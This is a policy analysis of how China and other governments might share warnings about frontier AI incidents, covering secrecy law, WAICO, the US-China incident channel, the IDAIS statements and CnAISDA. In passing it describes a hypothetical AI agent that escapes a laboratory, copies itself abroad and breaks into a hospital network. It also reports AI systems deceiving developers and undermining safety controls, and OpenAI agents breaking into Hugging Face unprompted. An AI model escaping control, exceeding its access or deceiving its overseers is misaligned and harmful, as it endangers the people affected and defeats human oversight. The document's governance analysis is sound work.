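Chinese institutions publish frontier risk research. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's test results and Concordia AI's risk scores are often unflattering to Chinese companies. The existing rules therefore leave researchers room to publish detailed evaluation results, at least for models that are already public.

Open weights also allow foreigners to find dangers themselves, as the British tests of Kimi K3 showed. But foreigners may be losing this option. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without weights. They also report that Z.ai alerted organisations to flaws in their systems before it released the weights of GLM-5.3 in August, which shows that a Chinese developer can give a targeted warning.

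Other fields have more settled arrangements, in which people know which body should send a message and roughly what it should contain. China belongs to the 1986 convention under which states notify one another of nuclear accidents that could spread radiation across borders. CNCERT exchanges information with foreign teams through FIRST and APCERT. Under the International Health Regulations, China must notify the World Health Organization of a potential international health emergency within 24 hours of assessing it.

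Public health also shows how such arrangements can fail. In January 2020 a Shanghai team led by the virologist Zhang Yongzhen published the first genome of the new coronavirus, after health officials had told laboratories not to release such information without permission. The authorities closed his laboratory for "rectification" the next day. China officially shared genome data at almost the same time, so the government accepted that the information should go abroad. The dispute was over who could release it and when. An AI laboratory with an urgent warning could face the same dispute.

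### Restrictions in other countries

Other countries also control this kind of information. The 10²⁶ threshold in the October draft also appeared in an American export rule on model weights, which Washington rescinded in May 2025 before companies had to comply. A Shenzhen government trade bulletin reported in June 2026 that the US Commerce Department had barred foreign entities from using two AI models, and a July issue reported that the department had withdrawn an export control order on Anthropic's core models. Global Times' *China's dynamic adjustments to its tech export management* also cites controls on advanced technology in the EU, Japan, the UK and South Korea. American officials classify some evaluations too, and would be unlikely to send Beijing the results of top-secret nuclear evaluations of a model.

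The comparison justifies controls on model weights and weapons-related details, but not leaving Chinese researchers unsure whether they can legally give a general warning.

### Ways to make sharing safer

The commerce ministry has come closest to proposing a remedy. It wants automatic licences for some exports of restricted AI technology, including open-source releases, joint research that uses overseas resources, and work on international standards. In published answers to journalists, the ministry said that such exports could go ahead almost as soon as the company reported them. It also promised extra help for technology sharing among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in 2025. The proposal would suit a planned research project on model safety. It would not cover technologies under an export ban, and a licence from the commerce ministry would not settle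 whether a document was a state secret.

No published Chinese proposal appears to include a pre-cleared template for AI warnings, but the CAC could write one with the secrecy and state security authorities. It could state the type of model, what went wrong, when it happened and what others should do, and leave out user data and attack instructions. A laboratory that filled in only those fields could send the warning within hours. Under an implementing regulation in force since September 2024, bodies with classification powers draw up lists of their secrets, according to China Justice Observer's *China Updates Regulation for State Secrets Law* (2024). The authorities could build on this by publishing a matching list of AI safety information that is not secret.

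A designated channel would help with information too sensitive for a template. A laboratory could give CNCERT the full details, and CNCERT could pass on a version that officials had cleared. But CNCERT staff must protect work secrets and might wait for their superiors' permission. The channel could also become the only lawful one, which would leave researchers worse off than they are now. It would be better to let laboratories send template warnings directly and use CNCERT for more sensitive information.

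A safe harbour would protect people who share defined safety information in good faith. The "safe harbor" in the Model AI Law's third version has a different purpose and does not protect warnings to foreigners. The State Secrets Law offers a possible basis for protecting such warnings. Under Article 4, people must lawfully disclose information when laws or administrative regulations require it. The State Council could therefore issue a regulation requiring developers to share certain warnings with affected companies, including foreign ones. A rule from the CAC alone might not be enough. The State Council would also need to make clear that sharing under the regulation does not count as "illegally" providing data under the Counter-Espionage Law, the charge researchers would have most reason to fear.

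## What has Beijing proposed for sharing AI risk information between states?

Most of Beijing's international proposals since 2023 set broad goals but don't specify who abroad would receive and act on a warning from a Chinese laboratory that had permission to send one. They also don't specify which events would justify a warning between governments or which office would send it, though governments would need to agree on both in advance. The only mechanism meant for warnings about particular events is the incident channel that China and the United States announced in September 2026, and neither government has published rules for it.

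### Three plans for global cooperation

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. In it, Beijing called on all countries to "enhance information exchange and technological cooperation on the governance of AI". That mainly means exchanging ideas about rules and standards. Beijing also wanted governments to test AI systems according to their level of risk and respond quickly to problems, but it proposed no procedure for telling another country about a failure.

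In the Initiative, Beijing extended its concern with content into foreign policy by opposing the use of AI to manipulate public opinion, spread disinformation or interfere in other countries' internal affairs. It also called for joint action against misuse by terrorists and organised criminals, which is more relevant to frontier AI emergencies.

The Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 is more explicit about emergencies. Beijing asked countries to assess AI risks promptly, share information about threats and develop emergency responses. It also proposed open platforms for exchanging good practice in AI safety. These are the right components for an alert system, but the plan names no contact points and sets no deadlines.

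A year later, the National Development and Reform Commission and other departments published an action plan for AI cooperation and development, on the same day that Xi told the Shanghai conference that AI must stay under human control. According to a summary by 工业控制系统信息安全技术国家工程研究中心, a national engineering research centre, the plan has eight actions. One is "safety governance collaboration" (安全治理协作), and the others cover data, computing power, open-source technology, uses of AI, training, common rules and standards, and AI for good. The summary doesn't mention incident reports or emergency response, though the plan itself may. The balance of the eight actions suggests that Beijing is mainly offering other countries help with development.

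### What WAICO's members signed

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at the 2025 World AI Conference (WAIC), where Premier Li Qiang complained that AI governance was fragmented, according to Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025* (2025). The proposal did not win formal approval that year, according to MITSMR Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai.

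Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) names Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia among the founders of the organization (WAICO). The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* adds Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela. Fudan University reports that representatives of Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia and Tanzania also signed on 31 July. None of these reports lists the United States, so WAICO could not by itself connect the United States and China, the two countries with the most capable models.

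China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. According to the engineering centre's summary of the agreement, WAICO's tasks are to promote international cooperation and global governance, and to ensure that AI develops in a beneficial, safe and fair direction. But these official and industry summaries mention no duty to report incidents, no emergency contact and no power to inspect a developer.

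WAICO could still be useful in an emergency if its members gave it that role. Many of them have few AI specialists, and an alert about an escaped agent is of little use to a government with nobody to trace it. WAICO could train response teams and keep a list of people to call. It would have a much harder time getting test results from Chinese developers, since they do not have to give most of them to their own government.

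### From Geneva to the trade talks

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese delegation objected to American technology restrictions and said the United Nations should be the main channel for AI governance. The two sides did not set up an alert system or hold a second round of talks before President Joe Biden left office. In November 2024, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

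At their summit in Beijing in May 2026, Xi and President Donald Trump planned new bodies on trade and investment. The AI talks later moved into the same economic channel. Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning was asked on 7 September whether a dialogue was coming and said only that the two sides were in contact about AI, according to Phoenix Television.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave more details after meeting Vice Premier He Lifeng's team in New York on 20 September. He said Washington had proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that threaten national security, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua. Sing Tao Daily, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported that he also spoke of an emergency hotline and of reaching a common view on major risks such as out-of-control agents. By these accounts, the United States proposed the alert system and Beijing accepted it,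 although the system fits China's 2025 call for sharing threat information.

China's commerce ministry described the meeting more cautiously. In Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), its spokesman called it the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism and promised to stay in close touch. It was the first only under that mechanism, since the Geneva talks had taken place more than two years earlier.

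### Two accounts of the September agreement

Trump and Xi met in Washington later that week. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis*, a commentary for the American think tank Institute for Security and Technology, that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. Hours later the White House published a fact sheet announcing the incident channel and a dialogue. The leaders had therefore reached an understanding, but no public text yet set out what each government had to do.

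The White House said the channel should help de-escalate serious incidents, while the separate dialogue covers risks and benefits, according to the Greek technology site InfoCom. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House called the dialogue the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said both leaders had agreed to use that term. A caption in Abiri's Caixin essay, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), gives the Chinese version as a channel for "AI-related incidents" (人工智能相关事件) and a "China-US AI Dialogue".

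The lack of a definition of an incident matters more than the names. "AI-related incidents" could mean anything from an escaped agent to a political deepfake. Bessent's phrase about threats to national security is narrower, but each government defines national security for itself, and China's definition includes ideology. If Beijing used the channel to complain about hostile content while Washington expected warnings about escaped agents, both would soon stop taking the messages seriously.

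### Did the November exchange take place?

The White House had said the dialogue would meet by November. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He also said they had agreed on a direct channel for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, spoke at the same event. A summary of both speeches, ifeng's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能* (2026), reports that Xie called for more cooperation on science and technology in general. All of its details about AI come from Bessent.

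Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, but that meeting does not appear to have been the promised dialogue. Five days later, Caixin still reported that the next round was set for November. United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reported that both sides had confirmed the round for 27 November and were preparing it under the trade mechanism, but no other report appears to confirm that date. By the end of November, neither government seems to have announced that the round had taken place or said who would run the channel and when they would use it.

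Trump and Xi made broader promises at their meeting. Bessent said on 20 November that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks contains this agreement. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's account does not mention military systems. According to Xinhua's version, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi proposed that the two countries prevent AI security risks and keep AI "under human control".

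The Chinese wording is broad enough to include Bessent's promise, so the accounts are consistent. But the published Chinese text contains no specific military commitment that an American official could accuse Beijing of breaking. The governments also have not explained how they would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI but did not say what they would contain or when the two countries would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). In September he had been reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to protect the American lead in AI. The change is encouraging, but officials do not have anything to put into practice yet.

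### What each mechanism leaves open

The table asks the same five questions of each proposal. The answers for the 2026 plan and WAICO come from published summaries.

| Mechanism | What triggers a message? | Who sends it? | Who receives it? | How fast? | Can the recipient verify it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global AI Governance Initiative, 2023 | Not specified | Countries in general | Countries in general | No deadline | No procedure |
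| Global AI Governance Action Plan, 2025 | Threats, undefined | Countries in general | Countries in general | No deadline | No procedure |
| Cooperation and development plan, 2026 | None mentioned | None mentioned | None mentioned | None mentioned | None mentioned |
| WAICO agreement, 2026 | None mentioned | None mentioned | None mentioned | None mentioned | None mentioned |
| US-China incident channel, 2026 | "Serious" incidents, with no public threshold | Either government; no office named | The other government; no office named | "Prompt", in EconoTimes' account of Bessent's remarks | No public procedure |

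Experts who spoke to VOA suggested different triggers. Paul Triolo of DGA-Albright Stonebridge thought a likely trigger was an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson would distinguish accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI.

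Suppose the agent that escaped from the Beijing laboratory copies itself to a server in Oregon and enters an American hospital's network. Under Triolo's trigger, China would send a warning as soon as it learned of the intrusion. If the governments instead waited for serious harm, the hospital might already have lost its patient records. A trigger based on research accidents could prompt a warning before the agent reached the United States, but it would also require Beijing to reveal laboratory failures that might never affect anyone abroad.

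How quickly a warning reaches network defenders would also depend on who receives it first. Bessent leads the American side of the dialogue, but his department does not defend hospital networks, so it would have to pass the warning on to cybersecurity officials. If Chinese secrecy rules let CNCERT share the details, it could probably reach American network defenders faster through the international associations of response teams, so a new political channel may add little for ordinary technical warnings.

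It would be most useful for explaining intent. American officials who traced an attack to Beijing might assume that the Chinese government had ordered it. A quick message that an AI agent had escaped could stop them from retaliating. Bessent gave a similar reason for the dialogue, saying it should prevent misunderstandings between the two systems. Sisson added that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly.

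The Americans could verify only part of such a message. They could compare the server addresses, times and methods in the warning with their own records. If these matched, they would know that China had described a real intrusion, but not that it was accidental, since a government could also report a deliberate attack as an escape. Activity logs from the laboratory would help, though they might contain trade secrets or important data that the company could not lawfully export. Triolo expects the channel's survival to depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

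An absence of warnings would be even harder to check. If Beijing sent none for a year, Washington could not tell whether Chinese laboratories had suffered no serious incidents, had failed to report them or had reported them to officials who kept quiet. China would have the same problem with American silence, although OpenAI has publicly disclosed some of its own failures. As a modest start, each side could explain an incident that is already public. The Americans could discuss the Hugging Face attack, and the Chinese could discuss Kimi K3's behaviour in the British test. Each would learn what the other considers a useful report without having to reveal a new secret.

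### Should the United Nations run it?

Beijing prefers to put AI governance under the United Nations. Yao et al. (2026) argue for this in *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends*, a report from Fudan University in Shanghai. They warn against a closed system of rules written by a few countries and want developing countries to gain computing power, skilled people and tools for evaluating safety. They also say governments should draw clear red lines on security.

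The argument for including more countries is strong when the danger spreads beyond China and the United States. If a Chinese chatbot helped someone plan a biological attack in Kenya, the Kenyan government might not receive a warning through a bilateral channel. Existing international rules would require health officials to report a resulting outbreak, but by then people would be ill, and the rules do not require anyone to identify the model.

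Existing UN bodies are poorly suited to urgent alerts. Yao et al. describe a scientific panel of 40 experts and a global dialogue that first met in Geneva in July 2026. The panel can assess evidence and the dialogue can bring governments together, but neither operates an emergency line. China and the United States could set up a fast channel now, using a format the UN has helped develop, and open it to other countries later. This would be quicker than waiting for nearly 200 governments to agree on what counts as an AI incident.

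The United States may resist even a duty to send warnings. Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA. Such a duty need not restrict what a company may build, but American officials who distrust UN regulation may still see it as regulation.

### Can either side rely on the other?

China's record on crisis communication gives some basis for American doubts about its commitments. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. In July 2024, Beijing suspended nuclear arms control talks in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan. A channel that closes whenever relations deteriorate would be unavailable when a misunderstanding was most dangerous.

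Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the September results may be close to the limit of what the relationship allows. He argues that cooperation is harder because China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up. But he thinks dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and build confidence. That is a reason to start with small exchanges whose usefulness each side can judge.

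Beijing has its own doubts because it sees the United States as using export controls to hold back China's development while asking for China's help with safety. Yao et al. say such controls make cross-border cooperation more expensive. Cui Fan of the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing says in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) that Washington appears to want joint risk management while keeping its technological advantage.

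That is a fair description of American policy, since Bessent called American laboratories' lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. But a country that wants to stay ahead can still rationally warn a rival about an escaped agent. China's objection has also been harder to defend since October, when its own ministries proposed export controls on advanced models.

The more practical problem is that the same officials handle both trade and AI. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that Bessent's department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. China's commerce ministry, which had announced the first AI dialogue, threatened countermeasures, as The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip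 row* reports. If trade talks broke down, the AI dialogue could stop too. The governments could reduce this risk by having technical staff run the incident channel and answer messages regardless of what happens in the trade talks.

Those staff could share only what they knew, and Chinese developers do not yet have to report many frontier risks to their government. In July 2026 TC260 began recruiting organisations to help draft a national guidance document on emergency management for AI applications, according to the engineering centre's bulletin. The document could give Chinese companies and officials a common definition of an incident, which they would need before agreeing on one with the Americans. But such guidance is advisory, and a document about applications may not cover an agent that escapes before release.

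## What have Chinese scientists and China's AI safety association proposed?

In October 2023, Chinese and Western scientists began meeting to discuss extreme AI risks, seven months before the American and Chinese governments held their first talks on AI, in Geneva. The scientists' meetings, called the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), are Track II, meaning that experts talk without formally representing their governments. Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University started them with two Western computer scientists, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. All five meetings so far have ended with a joint statement.

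The participants' proposals describe emergency measures in more detail than Beijing's diplomatic proposals do, and they focus on mass harm and loss of control rather than content security. Several participants helped create CnAISDA, China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. No government has to follow the proposals, so their effect depends largely on whether Chinese officials are persuaded by them.

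### From red lines to emergency plans

At the first meeting, near Oxford, the scientists called for coordinated global action to stop uncontrolled frontier AI from posing "unacceptable risks to humanity". In Beijing in March 2024 they set out red lines, saying that developers should not build AI that can copy or improve itself autonomously, seek power, deceive its creators, carry out cyberattacks or help people make weapons of mass destruction. The next day they presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials, who were enthusiastic, according to the organisers' own account in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*.

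Participants at the Venice meeting in September 2024 made emergency preparedness one of their three main proposals. In Shanghai in July 2025, they focused on preventing loss of control over AI, citing evidence that some systems already deceive their developers and undermine safety controls. They called for compulsory safety evaluations, red lines that outsiders could verify, and systems designed to be safe from the start. In London in April 2026, they turned to the misuse of AI for cyber and biological attacks.

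The table lists the signatories who worked at Chinese institutions, with their posts where they first appear.

| Statement | Signatories from Chinese institutions |
|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Andrew Yao (dean, Tsinghua's Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences and Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute); Zhang Ya-Qin (founding dean, Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research); Zeng Yi (professor, Chinese Academy of Sciences); Zhang Hongjiang (founding chairman, Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, or BAAI) |
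| Beijing, March 2024 | The four Oxford signatories; Fu Ying (former vice foreign minister, now at Tsinghua); Xue Lan (dean, Tsinghua's Schwarzman College); Huang Tiejun (chairman, BAAI); Wang Zhongyuan (director, BAAI); Yang Yaodong (assistant professor, Peking University); Zhang Peng (chief executive, Zhipu); Li Hang (head of research, ByteDance); Tian Tian (chief executive, RealAI); Edward Tian (chairman, China Broadband Capital) |
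| Venice, September 2024 | Yao, Zeng, Zhang Hongjiang, Fu Ying, Xue, Wang and Yang Yaodong; Tang Jie (chief scientist, Zhipu); He Tianxing (principal investigator, Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute); Lu Chaochao and Yang Chao (research scientists, Shanghai AI Laboratory) |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Fu Ying, Xue, Tian Tian, He and Lu; Wei Kai (director, AI institute of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology) and his colleague Hu Naying (senior business executive); Xu Wei (vice dean at Yao's Tsinghua institute); Gao Qiqi (professor, Fudan University); Pan Xudong (associate professor, Fudan University); Fu Jie (research scientist, Shanghai AI Laboratory); Zhu Yibo (co-founder, StepFun); Brian Tse (chief executive, Concordia AI) |
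| London, April 2026 | Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, among others |

The first four lists of signatories include leading developers and, in Shanghai, staff of a government-affiliated institute. They include nobody from the CAC, the police or the emergency management ministry, which would have to carry out much of an emergency response. A senior official of Singapore's technology regulator did sign in Venice.

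### What the Venice plan would require

The scientists wanted each country to start at home by giving an authority the power to detect and respond to AI incidents and catastrophic risks. These authorities would then write a global contingency plan together. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), the signatories propose "emergency preparedness agreements" under which the authorities would commit to four things:

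- **Model registration and disclosure**, so that officials know which advanced systems exist.
- **Incident reporting**, for which experts and the authorities would design the procedures.
- **Tripwires**, or warning signs agreed in advance that trigger action.
- **Contingency plans**, so that each side knows what to do once a tripwire has gone off.

An international body would bring the authorities together and make sure every country adopted a minimum set of measures, including registration, disclosure and tripwires. It could later set standards for checking compliance. Countries could enforce the rules by restricting market access for those that broke them.

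Under a second proposal, authorities would define the tripwires by setting early-warning thresholds below the Beijing red lines. Models below these thresholds would need only limited testing, while developers of models above them would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative argument meant to convince other scientists that the system is safe. Governments could also require independent experts to approve the safety case before the developer continued training or released the model.

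With this in place, the Beijing laboratory whose agent escaped at 2 a.m. would have had one office to call. That office would already have had the model on its register, and its officials would have known their counterparts abroad. But the signatories did not define an incident, set a reporting deadline or say when one country must warn another. Washington and Beijing have left the same questions open in their incident channel.

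Enforcement is the weakest part of the plan. Restricting market access might work against a small country, but it would put less pressure on the United States and China, which already limit AI-related trade with each other. The signatories admitted that researchers still had to develop reliable ways to verify safety claims. They proposed funding this work, eventually with a significant fraction of global spending on AI research and development. Possible methods include independent audits, software records of what a developer has done, and mechanisms built into AI chips.

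### Threat sharing in London

By April 2026 the scientists had a much shorter timetable, predicting that within a year people with very few resources would gain some cyberattack capabilities previously limited to states. The full text in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) gives the United States and China a particular responsibility for coordinating prevention.

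The London proposal on risk information sharing is narrower than the one from Venice and probably easier to carry out. Governments and companies would exchange indicators of AI-enabled cyber threats, such as signs of a particular attack, to detect and stop misuse together. CNCERT already exchanges information with foreign response teams, so this exchange could start without a new international body. The scientists also welcomed cooperation between developers and Interpol to identify attackers.

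For prevention, governments and developers would jointly set thresholds for dangerous cyber capabilities. A model that crossed one would be tested before release, and its developer might have to delay its wide release. The signatories wanted "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". They thought delays were especially important for open-weight models, and wanted trusted defenders to get early access so they could fix flaws first.

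On biology, they proposed graded oversight similar to the safety levels for laboratories that handle pathogens. Officials would get early access to models that might help someone make a dangerous pathogen. The signatories also wanted every country to require companies that make genetic material to screen orders. Screening would be a useful second barrier if the chatbot customer growing a virus had to order genetic material. The supplier might notice the danger even if the chatbot had already helped or the customer had used a downloaded model that nobody could monitor.

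Loss of control is mentioned only near the end, as one of the broader future risks. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) also treats it as secondary. The focus on attackers makes political sense because governments already agree that terrorists are a threat. But less than three months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without a malicious user telling them to.

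### An expert report close to the CAC

Zeng Yi has pursued similar ideas through a more official forum. In November 2025 he and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led a report for the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises. Around 40 experts contributed, including staff from Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and MiniMax, and Zhang Linghan, who led the Scholars' Draft of an AI law.

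The experts propose a cross-border monitoring network under the United Nations or a similar body. Companies and governments would use it to disclose what frontier models can do, share information about safety incidents, and regularly test models together. An appendix to the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* also proposes a cross-border reporting system for high-risk models, with the nuclear accident notification convention as a precedent.

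For extreme cases, countries would agree on rapid joint measures, such as suspending risky experiments, halting a model's deployment and freezing financial flows. Suspending experiments would let officials act before a model is released, which most Chinese rules do not allow. Freezing financial flows could stop an escaped agent from renting more servers. The experts cite the World Health Organization's emergency committee as a precedent, but that committee gives advice and cannot order a country to close a laboratory.

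The experts acknowledge that international rules usually take years to write, while AI changes monthly or even weekly. Yet the long-term platform they prefer would operate with a mandate from the UN General Assembly and could gradually create obligations through international conventions. Countries would need a simpler arrangement until that platform is in place.

The report's statistics are also weak evidence of how urgent the emergency measures are. Recorded AI incidents worldwide rose from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024, based on OECD data. More than 60% concerned robustness and digital security, human rights and privacy, or transparency and accountability. The figures show a growing problem, but they don't measure how often an AI system escapes or helps someone plan mass murder.

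The report also proposes a global network to trace and authenticate AI-generated material. AI Safety in China says the report could shape the CAC's views on safety because the conference has close ties to the regulator. But it notes that official accounts of the opening and plenary sessions barely mentioned AI and did not address AI safety.

### How CnAISDA began and what it does

After Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes in November 2023, some Chinese experts wanted one too. In July 2024 the Party leadership set a goal of creating a system to supervise AI safety, and groups in Beijing and Shanghai appeared to compete for the role. The organisers launched CnAISDA at a side event of the Paris AI summit in February 2025. The most detailed account is *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment study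 based on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents and media reports.

CnAISDA is a network of existing institutions, so the government did not have to pick one over the others. Its members include Tsinghua, BAAI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology. The China Center for Information Industry Development, an industry ministry body, is also a member, though it has little connection to AI safety. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may provide administrative support or represent industry's interests. According to MIRI, the association's leaders include Yao, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi.

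In June 2025 CnAISDA did not appear to have its own staff, research teams or budget. Its listed address and phone number were at Tsinghua. The British institute, by comparison, started with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. Fu Ying said CnAISDA had government support, but Singer and colleagues could not establish its exact relationship with the state. They thought the National Development and Reform Commission might be its sponsor.

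China's AI safety association mainly represents the country in discussions abroad and also advises the government. Some of its members test frontier models, but the association itself does not. This limits its usefulness in an emergency, when officials would need people who could examine a model immediately.

CnAISDA's best-known publication is the document it shared at the Paris launch. The English version proposes "early warning thresholds" for AI that may pose catastrophic or existential risks. The Chinese version mentions early warning (*yujing*, 预警) but no thresholds. The difference could be due to loose translation, but it matters because a threshold, unlike a general warning, commits someone to act at a certain point. Both versions say the world should have the means to curb dangerous models, and both call for action against disinformation.

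In July 2025, CnAISDA hosted the World AI Conference's first plenary on AI safety, according to AI Safety in China's *Special Edition*. At the plenary, the head of a state-affiliated research institute warned about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse of AI. CnAISDA also convened the session where Chinese companies revised their voluntary safety commitments.

### Could CnAISDA handle incident reports?

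CnAISDA could pass on an informal warning, because its leaders know many of the foreign scientists and officials who would need to hear it. In Paris it proposed more information sharing among researchers, companies and governments, but the proposal covered standards, regulation and technical research, not incidents. It doesn't appear to have published a reporting procedure or set up an emergency contact, and Chinese developers have no known legal duty to report to it.

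Sending a warning abroad would also be difficult. CnAISDA's members would face the same rules on secrets, data and undisclosed flaws as other Chinese organisations. One member, BAAI, is on a US trade blacklist, which could make American institutions reluctant to deal with the association. Foreigners can sometimes work with members directly, as Singapore did when it tested AI models with BAAI.

Ministries handle most official contacts. The head of the foreign ministry's arms control department led the Chinese side at an AI dialogue with Britain in Beijing in May 2026, according to MLex's *China, UK hold AI dialogue, back closer governance coordination* (2026). Trade officials handle the talks with the United States. CnAISDA could advise both the diplomats and the trade officials, but a foreign government that wanted an official explanation of an attack would still need to get it from a ministry.

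WAICO has probably taken some diplomatic attention away from CnAISDA, but there is little evidence that it has replaced CnAISDA. WAICO brings governments together, while CnAISDA gives foreign safety institutes, including those in countries outside WAICO, a Chinese counterpart. Neither appears to have a duty to pass on incident reports.

In 2026, a senator asked Xue Lan whether countries had come together to deal with the threat from AI. He said their efforts were "not enough and not very effective", according to a transcript from Tsinghua AIIG, the institute he directs.

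### Have these experts influenced policy?

Singer and colleagues think the CnAISDA group may be influencing China's leaders, citing Xi's remarks to the Politburo in April 2025. The experts do have access to the leadership. Xi has publicly praised Yao in a letter, Xue advises the State Council, and participants in the dialogues met senior officials in 2024 and 2025.

Similar wording is much weaker evidence. The table compares the experts' texts with later official ones and lists another source officials could have used for each idea.

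| Idea | Expert text | Later official text | Other possible source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning and emergency response | Venice, September 2024 | Politburo session, April 2025 | Emergency Response Law, revised June 2024 |
| AI that copies itself | Beijing, March 2024 | Framework 1.0, September 2024 | TC260's draft requirements, February 2024 |
| Keeping AI under human control | Shanghai, July 2025 | Xi's Shanghai speech, July 2026 | Science ministry's ethical norms, 2021 |
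| AI that deceives its developers or testers | Beijing, March 2024; Shanghai, July 2025 | Framework 3.0, September 2026 | Industry reports that TC260 cites |

In the first three cases, Chinese authorities had used similar language before the scientists issued their statements. The Venice meeting could hardly have shaped the Framework's first edition, which came out the day after the meeting ended.

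These experts may still have influenced policy years before the dialogues began. Xue chaired the advisory body that published the 2021 norms, which said AI should always remain under human control, so he may have helped put that idea into official language. Xi's July 2026 speech is a better candidate for recent influence, because DigiChina calls it his first known mention of loss of control specific to AI. But TC260 had made preventing loss of control a governing principle ten months earlier, so Xi's speechwriters did not need to get the idea from the scientists.

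The expert with the clearest known link to the Politburo is Zheng Nanning, a scientist who briefed its members at the April 2025 session. That July, he warned publicly that AI that repeatedly improved itself could escape human control. He is not on the lists of signatories for the first four dialogues. The leadership evidently hears about frontier risks from several people, which makes it harder to credit any one group.

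The evidence of influence on voluntary policy is better. Singer and colleagues see the AI Industry Alliance's safety commitments as a domestic version of those from the Seoul summit. By their account, Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign in Seoul, and MiniMax and 01.AI joined around the Paris summit. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a CnAISDA member, then pointed Chinese companies to American safety policies, so foreign ideas clearly reached China through the network.

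Legal scholar Zhou Hui, who led the Model AI Law, has cited leading AI scientists' warnings about human survival in an essay on AI legislation. He argues that the State Council should have explicit power to suspend the development or deployment of specific high-risk AI, under strict conditions to prevent abuse. China would need this domestic power to carry out the World Internet Conference experts' emergency measures, but Zhou cannot enact it.

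The experts have not yet persuaded the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) to make loss of control a high priority. Two of its employees, Wei Kai and Hu Naying, signed the Shanghai statement in July 2025. That November, CAICT published a safety report that ranked loss of control from highly advanced AI as a medium-to-low priority. CAICT considered the possible harm very serious but unlikely in the near term, and recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation. The Venice signatories had wanted countries to prepare however long such systems took to arrive.
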